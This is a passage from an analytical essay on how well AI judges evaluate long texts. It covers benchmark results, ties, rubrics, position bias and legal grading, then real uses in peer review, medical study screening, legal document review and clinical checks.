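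Chen and colleagues tested eight judges: Qwen3-32B with and without its reasoning mode, Qwen3-Max, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. They ran each judge in four settings: a bare prompt, a rubric (a list of criteria for the task), a reference text such as an expert's report or the correct answer, and both a rubric and a reference text. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge put in the same order as the experts or, on VerifyBench, the share of correct verdicts.

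Accuracy averaged 56.4% across the 32 combinations of judge and setting. Only 12 combinations exceeded 60%, and the best, Qwen3-Max with reference texts, reached 67.4%. General ability predicted accuracy poorly. GPT-5.2 scored between 45% and 53%, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B without reasoning scored between 55% and 61%. Turning on Qwen3-32B's reasoning lowered its average from 57.6% to 52.5%.

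### Ties and the 50% baseline

Chen and colleagues compare their 56.4% with a 50% baseline for guessing, but guessing scores 50% only if the judge always names a winner. On the two datasets of research reports, the judge scores each report separately and software compares the scores. Equal scores count as a tie, which is marked wrong unless the experts also tied. If a judge tied 30 pairs in a hundred, the experts never tied, and the judge guessed on the other 70, it would get 35 right on average, so the baseline would be 35%. Chen and colleagues also count failed runs as wrong, for example when the prompt was too long for the model or the model refused to judge a report about criminal law.

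On RealDeepResearch, GPT-4o-mini with a bare prompt had the lowest accuracy of the eight judges (35.4%) but the highest Spearman correlation with the annotators (0.35). Its tau was 0.29. These figures are consistent with the judge failing to separate about half of the pairs and ordering about 70% of the rest correctly. Such a judge would be useless to a developer who needs a verdict on every pair, but it might help one who wants to know which pairs clearly differ.

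Ties do not explain every low score. When GPT-5.2 judged the content of surveys with a rubric, it agreed with the experts on 20% of pairs. Its tau was −0.29, so it tended to reverse the experts' order.

Huang, He and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *Long-form RewardBench*, which tests whether a judge can identify the best of four answers. The judge fails an item if any worse answer gets the same score as the best one. On one set of questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 9.3% of the time when it scored the answers separately, well below the 25% expected from random picking, and 57.1% of the time when it saw all four together and chose one. A judge that scores long documents one at a time therefore needs a scale fine enough to separate them.

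### What rubrics and reference texts add

Averaging the eight judges' published scores for each dataset shows where the aids helped.

| Dataset | Bare prompt | Rubric | Reference text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | 54.8% | 70.8% | 62.7% | 70.3% |
| RealDeepResearch | 41.8% | 47.9% | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| SurGE, structure | 54.5% | 61.8% | 60.9% | 48.7% |
| SurGE, content | 58.1% | 49.4% | 54.3% | 53.4% |
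| WritingPreferenceBench | 57.7% | 57.8% | – | – |
| VerifyBench | 54.9% | 54.7% | 81.7% | 78.4% |
| MA | 51.6% | 47.6% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

Chen and colleagues report that reference texts raise average accuracy from 53.3% to 58.7%. Most of this gain comes from VerifyBench, where the reference is the correct answer and the judge only has to check whether the solution reaches it. Without VerifyBench and the creative writing, which has no reference texts, the average rises only from 52.2% to 54.1%. An expert's survey on the same topic helps the judge far less than an answer key, because a good survey can differ from the expert's in many ways.

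Rubrics helped most on DeepResearch Bench, where the experts had scored the reports on four defined criteria: comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions and readability. The average with a rubric was 70.8%, while the experts' reported agreement with each other was 68.4%. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but a judge with a good rubric seems to do about as well on these reports as another expert would.

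Rubrics made the judges worse at rating survey content and the clinical reviews. A plausible reason is that a rubric lists what to look for without supplying the knowledge needed to recognise it. A judge can check from the text alone whether a survey has a clear hierarchy of sections, but it has to know the field to check whether the survey covers it accurately.

Adding both a reference text and a rubric was slightly worse on average than adding a reference text alone, partly because of length. The four surveys on a SurGE topic total about 115,000 tokens on average, so a model with a 128,000-token context window has little room left for both.

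### Does length explain the errors?

Chen and colleagues sorted each dataset by length, divided it into quarters and compared the accuracy of four of the stronger judges, given a bare prompt, across the quarters. Accuracy generally fell from the shortest quarter to the longest on RealDeepResearch, SurGE and VerifyBench, but peaked in the second quarter on DeepResearch Bench. Some judges did better on longer creative writing, and on the clinical reviews the effect of length varied by judge.

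Length alone does not explain the errors. VerifyBench has the shortest texts of the six and still shows a decline, while DeepResearch Bench has reports of up to 158,000 tokens but shows no steady decline.

The declines may not all be due to length either. Each SurGE topic has one survey written by people, averaging 23,000 tokens, and three by automated systems, averaging 2,000, 42,000 and 47,000. The longest pairs mostly consist of the two long automated surveys, while the shortest consist of a human survey and a very short automated one. The longest pairs may be harder to judge because the surveys in them are closer in quality.

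In a more controlled test, Huang and colleagues had a model write answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens to the same prompts, then inserted false or harmful statements into one copy of each answer and sound statements into the other, at the same places. GPT-4o was less accurate at picking the sound copy of longer answers, even though these contained more errors (one per thousand tokens). It missed errors in the middle more often than errors near the beginning or end. A small reward model handled length better but was best at detecting errors near the end.

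Longer documents make it harder for a judge to find a particular error, at least for a 2024 model such as GPT-4o. Whether they also make overall verdicts worse depends on how much those verdicts rely on such details.

### Coverage mistaken for substance

Long answers can also mislead a judge by looking thorough. In one LongJudgeBench case, a user asked how to simulate an external electric field in Gaussian, a chemistry program, for a catalyst whose molecules might be oriented in different ways. The hard part was choosing the field's direction without knowing the orientation. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens and covered the program's commands and a rival program at length, but spent only a few sentences on choosing the direction. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26 out of 10, while the human score was 5.87.

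In another case, a user asked how Anthropic had implemented Streamable HTTP, a method of sending data between programs. Most of the 14,000-token answer was about a different streaming feature with a similar name. Qwen3-Max scored it 8.85 and people scored it 5.37.

Both gaps are about three and a half points. Two selected cases cannot show how often this happens, but in both, the judge erred because it treated material that looked relevant as an answer. That error would favour padded reports over direct ones.

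One remedy is to break the verdict into narrow questions. A checklist item such as "explains how to choose the field direction when the orientation is unknown" would have exposed a flaw in the chemistry answer. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests research agents on 44,102 such items, each about whether a report covers one relationship between two topics on Wikipedia. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed closely with human labels on single items (averaged F1 of 0.893).

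A report that mentions twenty topics once each can cover as many items as one that follows four topics in detail, so *DRBench Pro* arranges the items as a tree and scores breadth and depth separately. Breadth is how many of the main branches a report covers. Depth is how far it follows a chain of related facts, with less credit for a detail when the report skips the step leading to it. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two, so a report that is weak on either loses points. Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored about 54% on depth, but Grok scored higher on breadth (49% against 43%).

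Results are similar for financial reports. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three AI judges and three analysts with about ten years' experience checked 4,052 items. An AI judge agreed with an analyst 84.8% of the time, and two analysts agreed with each other 81.1% of the time. When the AI judges disagreed among themselves, the analysts also disagreed in 60% of cases, so disagreement among AI judges is a useful sign that a person should check the item.

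Judges can agree on individual rubric items and still disagree on which report is better, because someone has to choose the items and their weights. *ICBCBench* (2026) compared whole financial reports using rubrics written by experts. The AI judges chose the same report as an expert in 72.9% of pairs, while experts agreed with each other in 71.1%. The result is close to the one on DeepResearch Bench with a rubric.

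The newest judges in these comparisons are Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to computer break-ins, their averaged scores correlated 0.96 with a security expert's. They were slightly stricter than the expert, unlike the judge of the chemistry answer. But there was only one expert, and the scores were for narrow checkpoints in the agents' work, which are much easier to judge than the overall quality of a report.

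### Position bias

Swapping the order of two texts reveals position bias, because a judge that picks the same position both times has contradicted itself. Chen and colleagues counted how often judges contradicted themselves with a bare prompt. On creative writing, the share of contradictory pairs ranged from 10.6% for Kimi-K2.6 to 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini. On the clinical reviews, it ranged from 21.1% to 55.6%, and GPT-5.2 had the highest share.

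They averaged the results of the two orders, so a contradictory pair always counts as half right. If the judge named a winner every time, its accuracy on the remaining pairs follows from

accuracy on consistent pairs = (overall accuracy − c/2) / (1 − c)

where c is the share of contradictory pairs. The results for creative writing are:

| Judge | Contradictory pairs | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on consistent pairs |
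|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 51.1% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 58.4% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 52.7% | 55% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 58.8% | 65% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 55.9% | 57% |

Consistent judgments are not necessarily accurate. Kimi-K2.6 was rarely inconsistent but matched the evaluators only slightly more often than chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave inconsistent judgments on about six in ten pairs, but it matched the evaluators on 72% of the rest. If people read only the pairs on which it was inconsistent, they would still have to read more than half of them all.

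Position bias also varies with the material. On news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash but a strong bias in Claude Haiku 4.5. Order changed Haiku's verdict on 908 pairs, and on 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second. A developer therefore has to repeat the swap test for each new kind of document, even with a judge that passed it before.

### When the answer key comes from an AI judge

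Expert ratings are expensive, so some benchmarks use AI judgements as the reference. In four of the five parts of Long-form RewardBench, GPT-4o wrote scoring criteria for each prompt and scored the answers. Huang and colleagues then grouped one high-scoring answer with three lower-scoring ones, and kept the item if Gemini 2.5 Pro also chose the high-scoring answer over the other three.

Chen and colleagues object that this is circular. A judge scores well on such a test by agreeing with GPT-4o and Gemini, including where both are wrong. One possible shared error is a preference for length. In all four parts, the winning answers are longer on average than the losing ones (2,779 tokens against 2,090 for writing tasks). Huang and colleagues argue that longer answers often contain more useful information, which may be true. But if the two models favour length for its own sake, a judge with the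 same bias would score higher, and the benchmark could not reveal the mistake.

Despite the circularity, a model does not always do well on its own labels. When GPT-4o saw the four answers together, it picked the official winner between 47% and 60% of the time, depending on the part. This is well above the 25% expected by chance, but GPT-4o still often preferred a different answer when choosing directly than when scoring against criteria.

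The fifth part, on mathematics, avoids the problem because software can check the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the correct solution in 90% of pairs, while most of the trained reward models did so in about 70%. The test with inserted errors also avoids it, since Huang and colleagues knew which copy contained the errors.

### Two legal studies that disagree

Two studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions about AI judges of legal writing. *BRIEFME* (Woo, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) used briefs, the written arguments that lawyers submit to a court, from US Supreme Court cases. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini rated section headings from 1 to 5, using instructions based on guides to legal writing. Three people with legal backgrounds rated the same headings.

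The three human raters often disagreed, and some gave reasons so generic that Woo and colleagues suspected them of using AI. A co-author with legal expertise then scored each rating for fairness, without labels showing who had given it. For headings that summarised a section, the AI judge's ratings averaged 4.6 out of 5, and the human raters' averages ranged from 2.4 to 4.2. For headings that filled a gap in a table of contents, the AI judge averaged 4.9 and the human raters 3.1 to 4.3.

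Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, tested three models on the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a full judgment on an assigned case, and the official examining committee marked it against a pass mark of 50. GPT-4o then marked the same judgments with the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt.

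| Judgment written by | Committee, total out of 100 | GPT-4o, total | Committee, use of legal provisions out of 30 | GPT-4o, legal provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee found citations of articles that do not exist and, in the judgment written by GPT-4.1, a legal problem that was not in the case. GPT-4o missed nearly all of these errors. The gap between its best and worst scores was only five points, compared with 29 for the committee. The two were much closer on language and style, where the committee gave 7, 7 and 3 out of 10 and GPT-4o gave all three judgments 8.

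Differences in design could explain most of the disagreement between the studies. A heading in a brief averages 15 words, and the AI judge's instructions mostly concerned clarity, confidence and fit with the neighbouring headings. A judgment can run to thousands of words, and most of its marks depend on whether it applies the law correctly. The Polish results also suggest that an AI judge can assess legal style but not legal reasoning, which would make the two studies compatible. Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges confuse separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance. An AI judge would make this mistake if it gave a text a higher mark for legal reasoning because the prose was polished.

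The reference judgements also differed. The Polish committee marked the legal judgments itself under the rules of a real exam. In *BRIEFME*, one author of the paper read the judge's ratings and reasons and decided whether they were fair, which is an easier test than matching independent ratings. The human raters were crowd workers paid about $14 an hour, so beating them is easier than matching an examining committee. And o3-mini may be a better judge than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

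The Polish study has only three judgments, and the fairness ratings cover small sets of headings, with ten in the study of tables of contents. The Polish gaps are still too wide to be ordinary disagreement between examiners. GPT-4o's marks were 51 to 77 points above the committee's on a 100-point scale. By comparison, *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of automatic grading of legal answers, describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people marked each script. The highest and lowest marks were on average 6.5 points apart on an 18-point scale, or 36% of the scale.

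Woo and colleagues also used their judge's ratings to discard about 43% of the human-written headings as too weak, and to conclude that GPT-4o writes better headings than Supreme Court lawyers. If the judge, o3-mini, favours AI-written text, as many AI judges do, both results are less secure than the fairness ratings suggest. In their error analysis, the judge reliably separated good headings from poor ones, but the line between a 4 and a 5 was partly arbitrary, and two headings with the same wording received different scores, one a 4 and the other a 5.

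### Later legal studies

AI judges can be stricter than people when grading legal answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge with the official answer in its prompt agreed with people on 88.3% of answers to legal questions. It accepted only about 3% of the wrong answers but rejected 15% of the correct ones, often because they lacked detail. It therefore marked 62% of answers correct, while people marked 72% correct. The judge only had to check each answer against the official one, which is much easier than assessing an argument.

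For longer legal texts, agreement between AI and expert ratings again varies by criterion. In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts checked an AI's ratings of 50 AI-written appeal judgments. The correlation between the experts' ratings and the AI's was 0.77 for whether the verdict was consistent with the real one, but 0.45 for whether the facts were.

*BenGER* (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini's marks for solutions to German law cases with those of blind reviewers. The model's marks correlated 0.76 with the reviewers' average and differed from it by 10.8 points on average, while the reviewers' highest and lowest marks for a solution were 23.9 points apart. When its marks were compared with a single expert's, the model passed Calderon and colleagues' replacement test on human-written solutions but failed it on AI-written ones. Developers mostly need judges to mark AI writing, so a good result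 on human writing is weak support for using a judge to evaluate models.

A panel of AI judges can agree with experts better than a single judge does. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, cites earlier work in which a panel of three models agreed with expert marks better than its best member did, by up to 0.15 on a weighted kappa. But a panel can also hide disagreement among experts. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), 26 AI judges and three trained examiners marked the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. On ten answers, everyone agreed closely. On the other five, one examiner read the grading rules differently from the other two, and none of the AI judges reproduced that examiner's marks. A developer who saw only the AI marks would not have known that the examiners disagreed.

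In law, an answer can be right without matching the model solution, and German courts can overturn a mark if the examiner treated a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong. Nagl found no study that had tested whether AI judges give credit for such solutions or avoid penalising a candidate twice for the same early mistake. He concludes that the evidence supports using AI judges for practice feedback, for benchmarks and to assist examiners, but not to replace them where the mark counts.

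The rules also limit how much time an AI judge could save, because German examiners must read and assess every script themselves, even when one has proposed a mark.

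## Use in peer review, document screening and clinical checks

Scientific conferences, medical researchers and law firms often have more documents than they can read, and many already use AI judges on real work. Unlike benchmarks, their records can show whether people ended up reading less and who had to deal with the judges' mistakes.

### Peer review

Before a journal or conference accepts a scientific paper, other scientists read it and report on its strengths and weaknesses, usually without pay. Musgrave, a political scientist who reviews for journals, estimates that a substantial review takes a couple of hours. In The Scientist's *AI Assistant Tool QED Scores bioRxiv Preprint Quality*, the biologist Oded Rechavi says that even a fairly shallow reading takes eight hours.

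AAAI, a large annual AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and recruited over 28,000 people to handle them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added a clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The model examined every paper in five stages, covering story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could search the web for related work and run code to check the mathematics. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

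The reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under $1 a paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits. They contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers, so at least two people still reviewed each paper. Authors and reviewers also had one more text to read, and many complained about its length. If each AI review had replaced a two-hour human review, reviewers would have saved about 46,000 hours.

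Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses, each rating one review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the biggest leads in spotting technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). They scored worse for dwelling on minor issues (0.38 points), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

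These averages come from different mixes of raters. Authors gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews, while committee members gave 71% of the ratings of AI reviews. The gaps therefore partly reflect the difference between authors' opinions of the people who criticised their work and committee members' opinions of AI. Biswas and colleagues do report that authors preferred AI reviews more strongly than committee members did.

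Committee members' answers suggest that AI and human reviewers catch different things. About 47% agreed that the AI review found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% that it missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

The organisers also tested the system on 783 errors that a model had planted in copies of earlier papers. A single prompt caught 43% of them, and the full system caught 64%. The full system did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%). The stage for checking significance had caught 53% of the significance errors, so some of what it found never reached the final review. Similarly, respondents' most frequent criticism was that the AI reviews judged novelty and importance badly.

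Planted errors can also be used to compare models with people. In a 2008 experiment, 607 reviewers read papers on medical trials without being told that they contained deliberate errors, such as a flawed procedure for assigning patients at random, and caught 27% of the errors. A team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California has given such papers to 15 language models. According to a Polish news report, *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* (Geekweek), Claude Opus 5.5 caught 96% and the weakest model caught more than half. The models' average time per paper ranged from 1.4 to 16.3 minutes.

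The human figure is probably too low because nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found a reason to reject the paper. The computer scientist Nihar Shah called the comparison a little unfair because a language model does not stop looking. The 96% also measures only recall, so it does not show how many of the model's other criticisms were wrong or trivial.

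### Are the AI reviews better?

Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University work on rapidPeer, a service that pays academics to review drafts before journal submission. Times Higher Education reported in 2026 that they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers and had Claude Opus review the same papers. GPT-5.5 compared the two reviews in each pair and rated the AI review higher every time. Three former editors of leading journals compared ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements (87%).

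King said that they had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing. The editors' verdicts are stronger evidence than GPT-5.5's, since AI judges often favour AI-written text. But there were only 30 judgements, covering ten pairs. Even if all 30 were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from 70% to 95%.

Musgrave's main objection is that neither the editors nor GPT-5.5 saw the papers. They could tell whether a review was clear and specific, but had little way of knowing whether its criticisms were right. The proofreaders who checked book summaries without the books had the same difficulty. King and Worthington also ran no test to separate a review's form from its substance, and they scored reviews against a fixed list of criteria. Musgrave argues that such a list rewards covering everything, whereas a good human reviewer concentrates on the few points that matter. When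 Musgrave had Claude Opus 5.5 review King and Worthington's paper, the model called the paper's conclusions overstated.

None of this shows that the human reviews were better. Musgrave accepts that machines catch errors people overlook and calls the economic argument for AI reviews "close to irrefutable". An AI review costs cents, while a paid service like rapidPeer must cost hundreds or thousands of dollars per paper.

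King and Worthington cite studies in which AI favours conventional and majority ideas, and they worry that authors who all revise to satisfy AI reviewers may end up writing more similar papers. King also asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should be deciding what counts as good science. King and Worthington still suggest that some journals could drop routine human review. An author would submit the paper with an AI review, produced with the journal's official prompt, and a reply to that review. The editor would ask for a human review only if one seemed necessary.

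If a journal used AI reviewers, the ratings would depend heavily on the model it chose. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six models reviewed the same 150 papers at an average of 5.8 cents a review. Rank correlations between pairs of models' ratings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. Four of the models rated 80% to 99% of the papers "weak accept" or better, while Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet did so for only 7% to 17%. When asked twice for only a rating, Sonnet changed its answer on 6% of papers, so its severity was bias rather than noise.

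AI reviews can also make human reviews more alike. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, an economics paper, points out that two reviewers who read the same AI report may both repeat its mistakes and miss the problems it missed. Giving the report to only one of them keeps the other's reading independent.

AI sometimes does reviews that nobody would otherwise have done. Rechavi's company used it to score 57,455 biology preprints, most of them posted within the past year. Three reviewers spending eight hours on each would have needed 1.4 million hours. Papers with higher scores tended to appear later in higher-ranking journals, with exceptions in both directions. The company gained new information at a price it could afford, but it did not save 1.4 million hours of work, because no one had planned to do those reviews.

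### Selecting studies for medical reviews

A systematic review collects all the studies on a medical question, such as whether a drug works, and combines their results. Researchers search databases, screen titles and abstracts against written criteria, read the remaining papers in full and extract the data. The process usually takes more than a year.

Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, here means the share of relevant studies kept. Specificity is the share of irrelevant studies rejected. *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* compares a system called otto-SR with the usual arrangement of two human screeners. The last two columns of the table apply their rates to a hypothetical search that returns 1,000 records, of which 20 are relevant.

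| Screener | Recall | Specificity | Relevant studies kept, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 96.7% | 97.9% | 19 | 21 |
| Two people | 81.7% | 98.1% | 16 | 19 |

Finding three more relevant studies is worth two extra false alarms, because a false alarm means someone has to look at one more paper, while a missed study could change the review's answer.

The developers then reproduced and updated 12 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for its rigorous methods, in two days. They estimate that people would have needed 12 work-years. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in the typical review, the system wrongly excluded no studies and found two that the original authors had probably missed. A benchmark that used the original authors' lists as its answer key would have counted those extra studies as mistakes. The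 new analyses made a result statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one. *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (Price, 2025), citing a report in *Nature*, says the team updated one review in 20 minutes, though the *Nature* headline added that sceptics urged caution.

Other teams' results vary widely. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found 90% to 100% of the relevant studies in five reviews and reduced screening by 62% to 97%. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, a combination of models found every relevant study but reduced the work by at most 42%. The researchers attributed part of the variation between reviews to how clearly each one stated its criteria. In *Artificial Intelligence and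 Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, two open models found only 67.5% and 80% of the relevant studies, and the researchers concluded that neither should exclude studies without a person's approval.

### Trading missed studies for hours

Screeners can choose how cautious to make the judge. If p is the share of records that are relevant, the share that people no longer have to read is

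share removed = p × (1 − recall) + (1 − p) × specificity

*Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* applies this kind of reasoning to 515 prompts for models from 2024. The researchers assumed that a review takes 67.3 weeks of work, a fifth of it screening, and that 1% to 10% of the screened papers are relevant.

| Prompt | Recall | Specificity | Records removed | Weeks saved |
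|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most cautious | 98.8% | 8.7% | 8–9% | 1.1–1.2 |
| Best balance | 72.2% | 66.1% | 62–66% | 8.4–8.8 |

The second prompt saves over seven more weeks than the first but misses more than a quarter of the relevant studies, which few medical reviewers would accept. Better models ease this trade-off because they can reject more irrelevant records without missing relevant ones. By the same formula, a screener with otto-SR's rates would remove about 90% or more of the records.

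Even a large cut in screening work saves only a modest share of the effort in a whole review. *Reframing workload saving in LLM-assisted screening* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a letter to a journal, discusses a study in which three small models voting together reduced the screening workload by 79% to 91%. If screening is a fifth of a review, that saves 16% to 18% of the total effort. This makes otto-SR's other result important, because it covers extracting data from the chosen papers, where otto-SR was 93.1% accurate and people were 79.7% accurate.

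Using a model to read documents also lets researchers drop steps that existed only to save human effort. Reviewers normally narrow a database with a keyword search before anyone reads a record. *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases* compared a standard Cochrane search for randomised trials with an OpenAI model that read every title and abstract. The model missed no articles and let through few irrelevant ones, whereas the search missed one and let through many.

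### Sorting documents for lawsuits

In a lawsuit, each side may have to find and hand over the documents that bear on the case. *A Sprint to the Finish*, a guide from Everlaw, which sells review software, suggests that one reviewer can sort 60 documents an hour. At that speed, 150,000 documents take 2,500 hours. Law firms already shorten the work with older machine-learning programs that learn from reviewers' decisions and then show them the documents most likely to be relevant.

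The law firm Redgrave compared two products by the software company Relativity on 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. One was aiR, a language model that follows written instructions. The other was an older learning program that chose documents for a team of 24 reviewers. The firm wrote on Conventus Law that it had set a difficult standard, under which a document did not count merely because it mentioned opioids or their promotion. An independent expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. The published rates imply these counts for the sample:

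| Method | Relevant documents found, of 73 | Documents flagged | Flagged wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiR | 64 (87.7%) | 224 | 160 |
| Older program with reviewers | 47 (64.4%) | 120 | 73 |

Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* advertises a 98% cut in lawyers' review time. Cameron's sceptical commentary, *Gen AI TAR*, predicted that vendors would soon be using the figures in their slides.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found the comparison unfair. The older method got credit for a document only if the junior reviewers also marked it relevant, while aiR's choices counted as they stood. Applying one rule to both methods reverses the order:

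| Who has the final say | aiR, recall | Older program, recall |
|---|---|---|
| The junior reviewers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software | 88% | 97.2% |

The older program reached 97.2% only after reviewers had sorted 34,409 documents, so Cormack and Grossman also tried a program that learns from a sample of 2,000 reviewer decisions. It matched aiR's results within the margin of error and then sorted the whole collection in seconds on an ordinary computer. Cormack and Grossman helped develop this method, so they have a stake in the result, but the data came from Redgrave.

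The reading time aiR saves depends heavily on what it is compared with. At 60 documents an hour, reading all 34,409 documents takes about 570 hours and reading the sample of 2,000 takes 33. If Relativity's 98% is right, aiR needs about 11 hours. That saves some 560 hours compared with reading most of the collection, but about 22 compared with the small learning program. These savings don't account for the price of running aiR, which Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman.

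Both estimates leave out the time someone might spend on the false alarms. Judging from the sample, aiR flagged about 10,000 of the 45,004 documents, roughly 7,000 of them wrongly. If lawyers checked every flagged document before handing any over, they would need another 170 hours, and the saving would fall from 98% to about 70%. If they skipped the check, the other side would receive thousands of irrelevant documents, some perhaps confidential.

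The expert's answers were also open to dispute. The junior reviewers rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the reviewers accepted. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by overlap, the number of documents both parties mark as relevant divided by the number marked by at least one. The expert's overlap with the reviewers was 0.32. The AI judge, aiR, overlapped more with the expert (0.42) when marginal documents counted as not relevant, but less (0.28) when they counted as relevant. In earlier studies, professional reviewers overlapped by 0.16 to 0.35, and one expert who judged the same documents twice overlapped with himself by 0.60 to 0.81.

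### Why screening suits an AI judge

Screeners already have written criteria. *Beyond the Bar*, an early test of GPT-4 in a real legal case, notes that senior lawyers write their human reviewers a protocol of up to dozens of pages, which works much like a prompt. A publisher looking for the better novel has no such document. The criteria in law and medicine are also about whether a text contains something, and AI judges handle such questions better than questions of merit.

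A wrong decision about one email also does not affect the next. A team worried about missing documents can lower the threshold for flagging them and read more false alarms. Someone choosing the better of two novels has no such threshold to adjust.

People can also check a sample quickly, since each document takes about a minute. Redgrave's expert needed 1,000 documents to establish that aiR's recall was between 78% and 94%. The sample must be larger when relevant documents are rare. If only one in a hundred were relevant, finding 73 of them would take a sample of about 7,300.

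Most of these texts are short, however. Abstracts run to a few hundred words, and 60 documents an hour is one a minute, which is too fast for reading long ones. The savings come from handling many documents, so they are weak evidence of how well AI can judge a single long one.

### Clinical checks

The same caution applies to medicine, where experts' time is expensive even when the texts are short. A study from Rwanda, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, tested AI judges on 524 pairs of medical questions and answers. The AI judges cost 75 times less than clinicians' ratings but matched the clinicians on only four of eleven criteria.

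A related study, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, describes the human ratings. The researchers recruited six clinicians, seeking senior doctors with at least three years of experience, and paid them about $9.17 for each pair they rated. They planned 416 ratings in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda, 524 in total, so the AI judges probably rated the same set. At that fee, the human ratings would cost about $4,800, and a 75th of that is $64, or 12 cents a pair.

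An AI judge that matches clinicians on four of eleven criteria saves much less than four-elevenths of the money spent on rating. A clinician who has to read an answer to rate the other seven criteria can rate those four in moments. The savings are substantial only if the AI judge can take over whole answers, or if the developer needs only those four criteria. Savings shrink further with longer documents, because reading takes more of the rater's time and one reading is enough to rate every criterion. An AI judge that could be trusted on a novel's grammar and pacing but not on its ending would save an editor almost no time, because the editor would still have to read the novel.

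In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, an AI judge closely reproduced physicians' ratings of a chatbot's answers to patients' questions about medical procedures. The researchers recommend using the judge to pick out uncertain or risky answers for a clinician to read, but do not regard it as equivalent to a physician.

### When the saving is real

The amount of reading that people still do largely decides the matter. Suppose there are N documents, each takes a person t hours, people still read a share f of them, and someone spends C hours writing criteria and checking the judge. The share of human time saved is

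saving = 1 − f − C / (N × t)

At AAAI, f (the share of documents people still read) was 1 because people still reviewed every paper, so the saving was negative. With otto-SR's error rates, people would read about 40 of 1,000 records, so f would be about 0.04. Because of the last term, checking the judge is worth the effort when screening thousands of documents but not when judging two manuscripts.

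The formula ignores mistakes, which matter more for some uses than for others. For example, a publisher might want an AI judge to sift unsolicited novels. If the judge's scores and readers' average ratings follow a bell-shaped pattern, the judge's tau determines how many of the best books it would reject. The table shows the share of the top 1% that the publisher would lose with the weakest and strongest AI judges of whole novels described earlier, excluding one-pass judging and smaller models.

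| What the publisher's staff still read | GPT-4o, English novels (tau 0.152) | GPT-5, Chinese novels (tau 0.456) |
|---|---|---|
| The better half by AI score | 26% | 1% |
| The best tenth by AI score | 75% | 27% |

A publisher could use a judge as good as GPT-5 to reject half of its submissions at little risk, but if it used the judge to choose the best tenth, it would miss more than a quarter of the best books. These figures assume that the judge does as well on raw submissions as on published novels.

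An AI judge would also save fewer hours than it takes to read the rejected manuscripts in full. At about 6.4 hours a novel, reading the rejected half of 2,000 submissions would take 6,400 hours, but an editor can reject a hopeless manuscript after a few pages. If the rejected half would have taken 15 minutes each, the saving is 250 hours, and the AI judge's main contribution is reading past the opening chapters of books that editors would have stopped reading there.

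## Human judges who read AI summaries or check a sample

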